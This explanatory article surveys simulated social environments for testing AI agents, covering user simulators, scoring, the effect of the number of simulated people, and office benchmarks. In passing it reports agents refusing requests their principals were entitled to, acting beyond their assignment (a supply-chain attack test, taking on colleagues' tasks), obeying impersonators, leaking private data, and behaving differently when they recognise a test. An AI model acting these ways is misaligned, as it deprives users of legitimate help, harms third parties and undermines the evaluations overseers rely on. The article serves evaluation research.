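# Realism of simulated social environments for evaluating AI agents

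## What a simulated social environment is

A simulated social environment is an artificial setting in which an AI agent works among fictional people. An agent here is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as email, a browser or a command line. The customers, colleagues and bystanders around it are either entries in files and databases or characters that a second language model plays. Developers, academics and government institutes use these settings to test agents, and developers also use them to train agents. The agent usually works in a sandbox, a closed computer environment from which it cannot affect real systems. The value of a good result depends partly on how closely each simulated person resembles a real one and on how many people the setting contains, and each of these needs separate evidence.

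### A refund, turn by turn

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn et al., 2024) is a set of customer-service tests for agents. In one test, a shopper named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle.

The agent is the language model under test, and it plays a clerk at an online shop. It has 15 tools, which are small programs for tasks such as looking up an order, changing an address or taking back an item. The shop's database contains 500 customers, 50 types of product and 1,000 orders, and the agent can read or change it only by calling a tool. A written policy requires the agent to check the customer's identity first and to get an explicit yes before changing any record. It also allows the agent to process only one return or one exchange for each delivered order.

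The customer is a user simulator, a language model instructed to play the person the agent serves. The agent never sees the instructions, which give the customer's name, postcode and requests. She wants to return the bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. She is in debt and sad, and she keeps her messages very short.

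At each turn, the agent may either call one tool or write one message, and the simulator receives only the messages, so it doesn't see the tool calls or their results. A successful run goes roughly as follows. The simulator opens with a request, which the model words for that run. The agent asks who is writing, gets a name and a postcode, and finds the account with one tool and the order with another. It then looks up the prices of cheaper beds and chairs. The agent explains that the rules allow a return or an exchange but not both, and that returning the bottle would refund $54.04 while the exchange would save $41.64. Mei chooses the return. The agent lists the details and asks for confirmation, the simulator answers yes, and the agent calls the return tool with the order number, the item number and the credit card. The order's status changes to "return requested". The simulator then sends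 a stop signal, which ends the run.

A program computes the score only at this point, as the product of two numbers, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the correct return would produce. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contained both dollar figures. An agent that makes the right refund but leaves out a figure therefore scores 0. The check is fast and doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that breaks the policy by issuing the refund without asking the customer to confirm can still score 1.

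### How designers make simulated people

Most user simulators are language models with a prompt. *User Simulators Bridge RL with Real-World Interaction* (Lin and Tomlin, 2025) divides the usual prompt into the simulated user's goal and a policy for the user's behaviour, such as being concise. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to the refund test, uses a more elaborate prompt with separate fields for the reason for the call, what the customer knows, what they don't know, and what to do as the conversation unfolds.

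One of their shoppers, Ivan Hernandez, wants to know when his order will arrive. If it has not shipped, he wants to cancel the air purifier. If the shop cannot cancel just that item, he wants to cancel the whole order, but only if the refund goes to a gift card. He knows his user ID and city, but not his email address or whether the shop allows partial cancellations. The prompt has to include gaps like these as instructions, because the model has no real shopper's memory to draw on.

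A simulated user can have a persona as well as a goal. Barres and colleagues wrote two personas for the customers of a phone company. The easier one is a 41-year-old office administrator who is friendly and patient and handles ordinary phone settings well. The harder one is a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technical terms baffling, gets flustered, interrupts with anxious questions and volunteers no information.

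General rules govern when and how the character speaks. In *τ²-Bench*, the simulator must write one message at a time, withhold details until the agent asks for them, and never invent facts missing from the scenario. If the agent asks for several actions at once, the customer must reply that they can do only one. The simulator ends the conversation with one of three signals, for when the goal has been met, the agent has transferred the customer to someone else, or the scenario doesn't give it enough information to continue.

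The simulated person's memory consists of this text and the conversation so far. The prompt contains all the relevant information from the first turn, and no memory is kept after the conversation ends. Lin and Tomlin suggest that a good simulator would need more structure: distinct long-term, short-term and working memory, enough context to specify a particular person, and a drive towards a goal that persists over long periods of activity.

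Mei Davis is a live simulated person, meaning that a model or a script plays her during the run and she can reply or act. The other 499 customers in the shop's database are people on record, who appear only in documents, messages or databases. Yao and colleagues produced all 500 with a short program that picks a first name from a list of thirty, a surname from another thirty, one of twenty American cities, and some means of payment. If the agent mistakenly sent a parcel for one of the 499 to the wrong address, nobody would write in to complain.

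Live simulated people differ in how much they do unasked. Mei sends the opening message and from then on only answers. The phone company's customers have 30 tools, for actions such as switching off airplane mode or reseating a SIM card, but the rules let them use a tool only when the agent asks. To make a character act unprompted, a designer has to add a trigger such as a clock or an event. A simulated colleague might then edit a shared file halfway through the agent's work, or a customer might dispute a charge the next morning. The refund run has no character who acts unprompted. It also has no live third party, meaning someone affected by the agent's work who is neither its user nor its operator (the organisation that deploys it).

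### Why designers replace real people

The most obvious reason to simulate customers is cost. In *τ²-Bench*, with GPT-4.1 playing both agent and customer, Barres and colleagues paid about 9 cents per task for the agent and 6 cents for the customer, and about $40 to run every task once. Simulated customers also need no recruiting or scheduling, and many copies can talk at the same time. This helps even before testing begins, when Yao and colleagues ran each of the 115 shop tasks at least 40 times, or at least 4,600 conversations in total, to find ambiguous instructions.

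Repetition is harder still to get from human participants, because they remember. A shop wants to know whether an agent handles the same request correctly every time. Yao and colleagues devised pass^k to measure this. It is the chance that k separate attempts at one task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from c, and the final figure is the average over tasks. An agent that succeeds in 7 of 10 attempts has a success rate of 70 per cent, but its pass^2 is 21/45, or about 47 per cent. The calculation requires Mei Davis to come back ten times with the same problem and no memory of the earlier conversations, which is easy to arrange with a simulator. Her wording varies from run to run because the model samples its sentences afresh, while the database responds to a given call in the same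 way each time.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that a difference between two models' scores is evidence about the models only if both faced fixed, replayable or otherwise matched conditions.

Another reason to use simulation is safety, since some tests give an agent the opportunity to do serious harm, and nobody should be hurt by a test. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether a model would attack systems outside its assignment. Other language models wrote every tool response, so the model could not reach any real network or person.

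### Tests and training environments

The same simulated shop can serve as a test, where people read the score, or as a training environment, where an algorithm uses the score to change the model. In this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and the algorithm makes the kinds of behaviour that scored well more likely. *τ-bench* began as a test. *MUA-RL* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to agents that use tools while talking with a user over many turns.

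*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an environment as a set of possible states, a set of actions open to the agent, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action. A task adds a reward function, a distribution of starting states, a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count, and a point at which the attempt ends, so one environment can support many tasks. In the refund run, the states are the contents of the database and the conversation, and the actions are tool calls and messages. For a learning algorithm, Mei's replies are part of the transition function, just like the code that updates the order.

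When a simulated person is used to test a model, a flaw in the simulation distorts the measurement. In training, Lin and Tomlin argue, the algorithm will push the model to exploit any unrealistic feature of the simulator, so the model can learn ways of earning reward that no human would respond to. They still see few alternatives to simulated people besides training with real humans, because reinforcement learning depends on trial and error.

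### Dimensions of social realism

"Realistic" is too coarse a word for comparing settings like these. At least seven properties can vary separately.

| Dimension | What it describes | In the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | How many distinct people, each with their own aims and information, an agent can hear from or affect | One live customer; 499 others on record, with no aims |
| Density | How many people act in, or feel the effects of, a given stretch of the agent's work, such as one task or one hour | One per task |
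| Variety of aims | How far people want different or conflicting things | One customer's wishes, and the shop's policy |
| Faithfulness of behaviour | How closely each simulated person speaks and acts as a real one would | Rests on a language model and a short prompt |
| Connections | Whether people know, inform and influence one another | None |
| Persistence | Whether people, and their memories of the agent, outlast the run | None; the next run starts afresh |
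| Real consequences | Whether anyone outside the simulation gains or loses | None; no money moves |

The number of people an agent deals with is easy to confuse with density. An agent that answers 10,000 customers in a month, one at a time in separate chats, deals with many people at low density. An agent that spends an afternoon in a shared document with eight colleagues deals with few people at high density, because any of them may undo its work, contradict another's instruction or notice a mistake. Adding 10,000 rows to a customer database has little effect on either number or density.

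The phone-company tests in *τ²-Bench* are realistic in how the customer reports on his phone, but not in how many customers the company has. The simulated customer has a mock phone whose settings the program tracks. When the agent asks whether airplane mode is on, the simulator has to look up the setting and report it. In one scenario the SIM card is also loose, so the customer turns airplane mode off and reports that he still has no signal. By design, his reports come from the state of the phone rather than from the model's guess at a plausible answer. However, the company's entire database contains four customers, and only one of them ever speaks. These two aspects of realism are independent, so improving one would not improve the other.

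### Validity and awareness

External validity is the extent to which a result holds outside the conditions that produced it. Zhu and colleagues compare simulation to a wind tunnel, where engineers can measure a wing precisely but can't be sure the measurements hold in conditions they haven't tested. For agents, the result in question is often measured safety, the rate of harmful or unauthorised behaviour that an evaluation reports. The difference between a system's performance in simulation and in the world is called the sim-to-real gap, a term from robotics. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a paper from OpenAI, warns that traditional evaluation results "may not be well-correlated with model behavior in deployment".

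A language model may act differently once it identifies features of its environment as simulated. Souly and colleagues treat this simulation awareness as a limitation on their own results. Simulation awareness is a model's belief that the people or systems it is interacting with are not real, whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested.

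The two beliefs often occur together, but either can occur alone. A model might correctly conclude that it is being tested and still believe, rightly or wrongly, that the websites it can reach belong to real people. Or a model working in a real company might mistake a real colleague for a fictional character without thinking that it is being tested. The beliefs can also have opposite effects on behaviour. A model that suspects it is being tested has a reason to behave well, whereas a model that thinks a customer is fictional may behave worse because it sees no one to harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two beliefs. The scoring guide in *Value Leakage* (2026) counts a model's remark about being in a "simulated environment" as evaluation awareness, so a rate from that guide mixes them.

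A model can hold either belief without expressing it in anything it writes. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* therefore measures a model's ability to detect an evaluation separately from the awareness it puts into words. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) explains that asking a model "is this a test?" does not reveal whether it had recognised the test while working on the original task.

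## Why the number and density of people could change an agent's behaviour

Serving a single customer is fairly simple socially. The agent has to find out what she wants and stay within the shop's rules. A second person adds another set of wishes and a relationship between the two people that the agent has to take into account. They may disagree, or one may know something the other shouldn't. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 55 for 11 people and 300 for 25. The number of possible groups of two or more, 2ⁿ − n − 1, grows even faster, from 2,036 for 11 people to more than 33 million for 25.

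These figures are upper limits, because most pairs in a real office have nothing at stake between them. If 25 people work in five teams of five and deal only with their own team, only 50 of the 300 possible pairs matter. The 500 customers in the *τ-bench* database could form 124,750 pairs, but only one customer speaks.

### What another person adds

An agent that works as a small firm's shared assistant may receive conflicting instructions. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a chief executive who orders a halt to the development of a new model, while an engineer asks the assistant to continue the work and post updates on a personal blog. The paper defines the agent's problem as choosing the action a that maximises Σ wᵢUᵢ(a), where Uᵢ is how well the action serves person i and wᵢ is the weight given to that person's interests. The choice must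 also respect rules about whose orders prevail and who may see what. The weights matter only when there are several users, and Yang and colleagues argue that ordinary training doesn't supply them, because it puts every instruction under a single "user" label and reduces preferences to one reward.

Some of the firm's information is also confidential. The head of human resources is allowed to ask the assistant for the total salary bill, but an engineer who asks about pay cuts is not allowed to learn what the database contains. An assistant with one user can usually tell that user anything it knows about the work, but this assistant has to know which users may hear each fact.

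More people also make impersonation easier. For example, someone might message the agent under the finance director's name and ask it to pay a new supplier. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe two weeks in which twenty researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts and access to a chat server. They note that a displayed name doesn't verify a person's authority, and report that some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners and some were vulnerable to a faked owner identity.

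Coalitions require people who talk to one another. Suppose three account managers want a discount for a client and agree to each tell the agent separately that the firm has already promised it. The agent may treat their claims as three independent confirmations.

An agent can also harm third parties. If told to find a room for a board meeting, it might cancel another team's booking. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes a subtler case, in which somebody asks an agent "Who else saw the incident?" and it names the other witnesses. The agent has failed those witnesses even if it kept every fact about its own client private.

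The difficulty could come from the people themselves or only from the extra information they bring. Yang and colleagues tested this on meeting scheduling by giving one organiser all the participants' calendars, so that the agent faced the same constraints but only one speaker. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points across the four models they tried. The test measured competence rather than harm, but an agent that confuses one person's instructions with another's could clearly cause harm.

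### The mix of situations in a test

Complications like these affect a safety score according to how often they arise and how often the agent then fails. Measured safety is a weighted average:

M = Σ p(s) × f(s)

Here, s is a kind of situation, p(s) is the share of cases of that kind, and f(s) is the agent's failure rate in those cases.

In an invented example, an agent fails in 1 per cent of cases that involve one person, and in 5 per cent of cases where a third party's interests conflict with the user's. If a test has 95 per cent one-person cases and 5 per cent conflicts, the overall failure rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2 per cent. If deployment has 60 per cent one-person cases and 40 per cent conflicts, the rate is 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 5 = 2.6 per cent. The rate more than doubles solely because the mix of cases changes, since the agent behaves the same way in each type of case.

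A sparse test can even put two agents in the wrong order. Agent B, also invented, is clumsier with one person but better with conflicts:

| | One person | Third-party conflict | Test, 95/5 | Deployment, 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1% | 5% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Agent B | 1.5% | 2% | 1.5% | 1.7% |

An evaluator who records the two rates separately can correct the mix afterwards. Weighting each conflict case by 0.40/0.05 = 8 and each one-person case by 0.60/0.95 ≈ 0.63 gives 2.6 per cent for Agent A. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies the same method to sampled model outputs, weighting each failure by how much more likely it is in the target setting than in the sample. The method works only if the sample covers the failures in question. In a test with no conflicts, Agent A would have a failure rate of 1 per cent, but its deployment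 rate could be anywhere from 0.6 per cent, if it never failed in a conflict, to 40.6 per cent, if it always did.

A test with only a few conflict cases also gives an unreliable estimate. A 95/5 test of 1,000 runs contains 50 conflicts, and Agent A should fail in two or three of them. There is about an 8 per cent chance that it fails in none, which makes the corrected estimate 0.6 per cent (taking the one-person rate as exactly 1 per cent). There is also about a 10 per cent chance that it fails in five or more, which makes the estimate 4.6 per cent or higher.

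The remedy is to include conflicts more often than they occur in the real world. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which covers benchmarks that models almost always pass, samples most heavily where failures are likely and then reweights the results. It also keeps some ordinary cases so that no weight becomes extreme. If half of the 1,000 runs were conflicts, each conflict would have a weight of only 0.8. So a test can predict what happens in an office without being as crowded as one, provided that its designers know which situations to include and how common each is. This is hard to know because conflicting instructions, secrets, impersonation, coalitions and third parties can each be present or absent, which makes 32 combinations. Failure rates in the combinations may not follow from the rates for each complication alone. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*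 avoids guessing how common each situation is by starting from a uniform sample of real traffic, but only a developer that already has such traffic can do this.

Reweighting also can't correct for an unrealistic character. If real third parties press harder than simulated ones, and Agent A's true failure rate with them is 7 per cent, its overall failure rate in deployment is 3.4 per cent, however carefully the evaluator adjusts the mix. To find that error, the evaluator has to compare simulated individuals with real ones.

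### Many encounters

The number of people an agent deals with matters even when every encounter is a separate, ordinary chat, because more encounters make at least one failure more likely. If an agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in each encounter, the chance of at least one failure in m independent encounters is 1 − (1 − 0.001)ᵐ, which is about 18 per cent for 200 encounters. The agent is no worse, and a test result of 0.1 per cent per encounter is still accurate, but an employer who wants to know how likely a failure is in a month with 200 encounters needs the 18 per cent figure.

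The calculation fails if encounters aren't independent, and with copies of one model they often won't be, because the copies share the same flaws and frequently the same instructions. If one deployment in 1,000 starts with a misunderstood rule, and the agent then mistreats all 200 people it meets, the failure rate per encounter is still 0.1 per cent. The chance that a deployment has any failure is also 0.1 per cent, but when it happens there are 200 victims. If no two failures ever occurred in the same deployment, that chance would be 20 per cent, the sum of the chances for each encounter. The expected number of failures per deployment is 0.2 in every case. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this expected number, the failure rate times the volume of queries, to extrapolate to deployment. The figure is safe to use when nobody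 knows how failures cluster, but it can be the same for scattered small mishaps as for one disaster.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyses an extreme form of this shared risk. In its model, all copies of an agent face the same choice between finishing a task and observing a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task in 80 per cent of generations and conduct in the other 20 per cent, and copies that choose wrongly leave no successors. A copy that always chooses the task is right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for one that chooses the task 80 per cent of the time and conduct otherwise. But if every copy always chooses the task, they all disappear the first time the environment rewards conduct. A sandbox that rewards only task completion favours always choosing the task. The paper illustrates its theory with small neural networks, so it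 does not prove that the same holds for language models, but it suggests a risk in training agents where there is nobody to treat badly.

Density also makes encounters less independent, because one can alter the next. If an agent leaks a password in a shared channel instead of a private chat, it reaches everyone there rather than one customer, and any of them can use it in their next request. The failure rate may also change as a conversation goes on. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku's privacy score fell from 0.97 in the first round of conversation to 0.82 by the fifth, so a single failure rate per encounter would not describe its behaviour.

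### Colleagues as a safeguard

Crowded settings can also be safer than sparse ones, because people who might be harmed can object and colleagues can catch an agent's mistakes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten colleagues see each step the agent takes and each has a 20 per cent chance of noticing and stopping a harmful one. If they act independently, all ten will miss it 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, of the time, so a 1 per cent rate of harmful steps becomes a 0.11 per cent rate of completed harm. Ten colleagues who each assume that somebody else has checked may do no better than one. A sandbox in which the agent works alone lacks these safeguards, so it may overstate the danger.

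Other people's presence might also change what the agent does. The closest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who took episodes in which an attacker tries to get restricted information out of an agent and reran them without the other speakers. GPT-5.2 leaked in 32 per cent of episodes when alone with the attacker and in none when legitimate users were present. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B also leaked less in company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse in company, with a privacy score of 78 compared with 90 alone. Yang and colleagues suggest that the other three models improved because legitimate users "anchor the policy", which isn't quite the same as deterrence by witnesses.

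GPT-5.2's discretion made it less helpful to authorised users. Its score for serving them was 99.5 when they were alone with it and 60 when others were present. Whether the presence of others made the model safer therefore depends partly on whether refusing a legitimate request counts as a failure. Li and Shi count it as one. They tested 13 models that act for one person while talking to another, and three failed in more than half of the cases, mostly by refusing things that the person they represented was entitled to ask for. A score based only on leaks would have rated those three models very highly.

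### What extra simulated people cost

One live character, the customer in *τ²-Bench*, cost 6 cents per task, so ten would cost about 60 cents at that rate. In a shared channel, the total cost grows faster than the number of characters, because each character's model has to read what all the others write.

The harder problem is that one language model usually plays everyone. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, warn that a simulated person who always cooperates can make an agent look more reliable than it is, and that an adversarial or over-literal one can make it look weaker than it is. When the same model plays 25 roles, such a bias recurs in every role and doesn't average out. If the errors of any two characters have a correlation of ρ, then n characters estimate an average only as precisely as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones would. If ρ were 0.5, a value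 chosen for illustration, 25 characters would be equivalent to about two independent ones.

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, argues that such errors multiply with errors elsewhere in an evaluation. If 30 per cent of the valid signal is lost in writing the tasks, 20 per cent in simulating the people and 25 per cent in judging the results, only 42 per cent remains (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). Caban presents this as a heuristic, not a theorem, and thinks it is too generous when one company's models do several of these jobs and share the same biases. Simulating more people may then add noise without adding much information. When Yang and colleagues had a weaker model play the meeting participants, the same agents' success rates fell by 3 to 28 points.

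### When a controlled test may leave people out

A sparse sandbox works better for some purposes. Zhu and colleagues compare testing an engine on a bench with timing a car's lap, which also depends on the driver, the tyres and the strategy. Both measurements are valid, but a faster lap doesn't prove that the engine is better. A test with one scripted customer is like the bench test because it can show which of two models follows a refund policy more reliably under fixed conditions. Adding a crowd of improvising colleagues would only make the models harder to compare.

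Studying the effect of people at all also requires control. Yang and colleagues could attribute the change in leaks to the other speakers because the instructions, the scripted attack, the user simulator and the ten-turn limit all stayed the same. In a real office, too much would have changed at once. Zhu and colleagues recommend testing robustness by holding the agent fixed and varying conditions chosen in advance, and the number of people would be a natural condition to vary. A sparse test alone can't measure the rate of harm in a crowded deployment.

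That rate could be higher or lower than the test's. Agent A misbehaved in 1.2 per cent of test cases and 2.6 per cent of deployment cases. If its human colleagues stopped more than about 54 per cent of the deployment failures in time, completed harm would fall below 1.2 per cent and the sparse test would have overstated the danger; if they stopped fewer, it would have understated it. Theory predicts a difference between sparse and crowded settings, but only experiments can show its direction.

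## How many people simulated environments contain and how many deployed agents meet

The number of people in a simulated company depends on who counts as a person. The shop in *τ-bench* has 500 customers if database records count, but only one if a customer must be able to reply. Counting is harder in several newer simulations because the model under test also plays the agent's colleagues. These colleagues can reply and make mistakes, but they share the agent's habits, and their mistakes lower the same score as the agent's own.

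### The environments side by side

Tests of social skill simulate the fewest people. *Can Agents Read the Room?* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentViSS, in which models act out scenes adapted from a television sitcom. Office tests tend to have more people. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents EntCollabBench, which divides a company's work among eleven roles. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) rebuilds a drug company from its own records. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) generates a fictional company and six months of its mail. In *MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026), language models run an online retailer week after week.

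The table also includes two older office tests, TheAgentCompany and EnterpriseBench, based on descriptions by Hua and Lian and by Zeng and colleagues. Neither description gives the number of coworkers, so those cells contain words instead of numbers.

| Environment | People on record | Live people or roles | How many bear on one task | Do they act unprompted? | Does state persist between tasks? |
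|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *τ-bench* shop | 500 customers | 1 customer | 1 | No, after the opening request | No |
| *τ²-Bench* phone company | 4 customers | 1 customer | 1 | No | No |
| AgentViSS | The characters in the scene | 2 to 5, all played by the model under test | 2 to 5 | They take turns to speak | No |
| EntCollabBench | Not counted | 11 roles, all played by the model under test | At least 2 | Only when a colleague delegates to them | Only between stages of one task |
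| TheAgentCompany | Not counted | Scripted coworkers | Not counted | Not described | No, each task resets it |
| EnterpriseBench | Staff in a hierarchy, not counted | None described | Not counted | Not described | No |
| WorkWorlds | Not counted; the agent can take any of 6 jobs | 0 | 0 live | No | No, every run starts from a fixed snapshot |
| AutoBuddy-Bench | At least 44 employees | None described | A requester and any recipients | No | Only within one employee's day |
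| MiniCorp | Not counted | A standing staff, all played by one model | Varies | Yes | Yes, from week to week |

MiniCorp is the only environment whose simulated colleagues are known to start things on their own and still be dealing with them the following week. In MiniCorp, AgentViSS and EntCollabBench, a single model plays everyone. Environments where the live person is separate from the agent, such as the shop and the phone company, have only one live person.

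Some common tests give the agent only one other participant to interact with. SOTOPIA, an earlier test of social skill, gives two characters private goals and lets them talk. In Petri, a tool for automated safety audits that Anthropic released in 2025, one model plays the user and also writes the results of the agent's tool calls. Bystanders exist only in what that model writes, so the number of people depends on the scenario and on what the model invents.

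### Scenes for two to five characters

AgentViSS contains 240 scenes from the first season of *Friends*. In one, Chandler says he is fine while his face and posture suggest he isn't, and Monica has to notice and respond kindly. Each character has a goal, a strategy for reaching it, a way of handling information (such as honesty, withholding or deception) and a way of handling conflict. On each turn, the model playing the speaker writes a public line and a private thought, updates the character's emotion and expression, and suggests who should speak next.

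Of the scenes, 160 have two characters, 59 have three, 17 have four and 4 have five. That makes 585 parts in total, or 2.4 per scene. On average, a character shares a scene with 1.6 other people.

Wan and colleagues also break down their results by group size, making AgentViSS one of the few sources of evidence on this question. They score each model on how well its character adjusts to what the others say and show ("interaction regulation") and on whether the character achieves its social goal. They ran every scene in two ways, with the model either describing the pictures in words first or working directly from the images.

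| Characters | Scenes | Regulation, pictures described first | Regulation, images only | Outcome, pictures described first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 160 | 53.7 | 31.6 | 75.1 |
| 3 | 59 | 45.0 | 30.8 | 79.0 |
| 4 | 17 | 47.8 | 32.2 | 68.0 |
| 5 | 4 | 30.9 | 25.7 | 65.9 |

The fall from 53.7 to 30.9 is compatible with the idea that larger groups are harder for a model to handle, but it is limited evidence. The last row is based on only four scenes. Models did slightly better with four characters than with three, and when they worked from images alone, their scores barely changed between two characters and four. The scenes also differ in much more than size, because scriptwriters usually write a different kind of scene for a larger group. Wan and colleagues call the analysis descriptive for this reason. A test that adds people to the same scene would be much better evidence. The scores measure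 social skill, not harm.

### Eleven roles in six departments

In EntCollabBench, each of the eleven roles has a name, a job and its own permissions. Ivan Park runs the first-line IT desk, Helen Zhou handles personnel cases, and Sophia Lin approves spending. Ivan's agent can't open the personnel system, so if a task requires a change there, it has to send Helen's agent a message with all the necessary information. Helen's agent then works separately, with its own memory, and returns a result.

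A run starts when one role receives a plain-language instruction that describes a business goal but doesn't say which departments to involve. The roles then pass work along until they finish or fail. The evaluators compare the changes in the databases and each role's actions with a reference solution. They delete the databases afterward, so if an agent misleads a colleague in one task, the colleague won't remember it in the next.

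Each of the 300 tasks involves at least two departments, but the company's total of eleven roles is a poor guide to how many people take part in a task. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62 per cent of the tasks, but strong models often exceeded 80 per cent when Yu and colleagues judged each role's contribution separately.

The gap comes largely from handovers. Forty of the tasks are chains of workflow stages, and a chain fails as soon as one stage does. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 78.3 per cent of the stages but only half of the chains. The reported percentages imply 120 stages, or three per chain. If so, the model passed 94 stages, including all 60 in the 20 successful chains. The other 34 were among the 40 first and second stages of the failed chains, so most failures came at the last stage, where a role typically has to email somebody, arrange a meeting or close a record using what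 earlier roles passed on.

In the traces, agents make some recognisable office mistakes. One asks a colleague to publish an article but doesn't attach the text. Another searches for an existing incident under the wrong identifier, finds nothing and creates a duplicate. A customer-service test with one caller is unlikely to catch such failures. But all eleven roles run on the same model, so the test doesn't show how an agent copes with a colleague who thinks differently. None of the roles represents a customer or a bystander.

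### Building the company before the task

Designers of office tests usually choose a task and then supply the files and characters it needs. Hua and Lian compare this to giving a job candidate a prepared case in an interview, whereas an employee joins a company that already exists. They set out to measure how much easier the prepared case is.

A company in WorkWorlds has three settings. The revision sets which version of the company's materials is in use. The date sets what has already happened, so that a quality inspector can't read an approval before it takes effect. The seat is the agent's job, which determines what the agent can see and change. Together these settings produce a complete view of the company from that job, including hundreds of files unrelated to the task. The designers add the task only after this view is in place.

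PharmaCo, the paper's main example, is built from records that a real company donated, with identifying details removed and the documents rewritten. Two experts with more than ten years in the industry turned events from the company's history into eight tasks, such as auditing a change of supplier or assessing a product's shelf life. Each expert also prepared every task in the usual way, by picking out the files that an agent would need. They chose a median of nine files, whereas an employee in quality control could see 775.

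Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol each attempted every task eight times, four times with the employee's full view and twice with each expert's selection of files, for a total of 192 runs. The agents met 76.7 per cent of the marking criteria with the experts' files and 68.0 per cent with the full view. The difference of 8.7 points has a 95 per cent interval of 1.0 to 15.6, which is wide because there were only eight tasks.

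Nearly all of the difference came from searching. Agents read the evidence they needed for 90.4 per cent of criteria when an expert had selected the files and for 72.8 per cent when they had to look for it. Once they had found it, they passed about equally often, at 82.7 per cent with the selection and 84.2 per cent with the full view. Hua and Lian checked this by calculating what the full-view agents would have scored had they found the evidence as often as the others. Those agents passed about 23 per cent of criteria without the evidence, so they would have scored 0.904 × 84.2 + 0.096 × 23, or roughly 78 per cent, which removes the whole gap.

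Claude Opus 5's lead over Grok 4.6 also shrank, from 14.2 points in the full company to 7.7 with the prepared files, which removed much of the searching that Opus 5 was better at. Switching from one expert's files to the other's changed the score on the same task by 6.6 points on average. On one task, defending a validation study, agents did worse with either expert's selection than in the full company, probably because the experts had left out some related records that made the evidence easier to understand.

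To keep the comparison clean, Hua and Lian let only the tested agent act during a PharmaCo run. The 8.7 points therefore measure the effect of a fuller archive of records, not of more colleagues, although a benchmark with either could be described as a "realistic company".

### A company with a past but no replies

AutoBuddy-Bench leaves even the task for the agent to find. It simulates an assistant that looks through an employee's mail, chats, calendar and files, works out what the employee still owes people, and does it. This requires a company in which the messages, dates and documents agree with one another. Chen and colleagues generate one in four steps:

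1. **The company.** A language model expands a short specification of the business, its workforce, the period and its software into a profile, from which a program compiles an exact plan of the population.
2. **The jobs.** The generator gives people dated employment histories, accounts, projects and outside contacts. Their access to files follows from their jobs.
3. **The events.** It creates transactions, experiments, reports and conversations, and links them in a graph that a program can query for any date. Code then works out the correct result of each task from these events.
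4. **The documents.** It lays out the company as mailboxes, chat channels, calendars and folders. A language model writes the documents, each tied to the underlying data.

One example concerns three experiments at a research laboratory, where a rule lets staff compare two training runs only if both used the same data. Run B has the best result but used more data, so the right decision is to promote Run A. The engineer's mailbox contains a request for a decision, and the agent has to find that request, the results and the rule. It never sees the answer that the program computed in the third step.

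The main results use a simulated company whose activity runs from 15 March to 15 September 2026. It yields 120 tasks, spread over 94 working days of 44 employees. Chen and colleagues tested 17 models, each three times. Average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines finding a task with completing it, ranged from 0.23 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.70 for Claude Opus 5.5. Weak models mostly failed to notice the tasks, while strong models noticed them but made mistakes in doing them.

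Agents made mistakes involving people who existed only on paper. Across the 51 runs, they took on 1,663 tasks that the employee didn't have to do. Sixty per cent were requests that somebody had already answered, and 28 per cent were addressed to a colleague. Claude Haiku 4.5 took on about 71 requests addressed to colleagues per run, while Claude Opus 5, one of the best models overall, took on about 17. A test with one customer and no other people can't show whether an agent will take on a colleague's request, because every request is meant for the agent. Agents also misjudged who should receive things. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 shared a document with one person but left out the three outside contacts who were supposed to get it.

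Chen and colleagues do not describe any coworker who can answer the agent's questions, which affects how the scores should be read. In one case, an employee receives two requests from the same person on the same day. The first, sent by email, is to send every unsent invoice of 1,500 or more, whatever its due date. The other, sent by chat, is to send unsent invoices that are overdue and have a positive balance. GPT-6 Luna treated these as conflicting versions of one request, asked which rule to apply, and sent nothing. It scored zero on both because the benchmark treats them as separate jobs.

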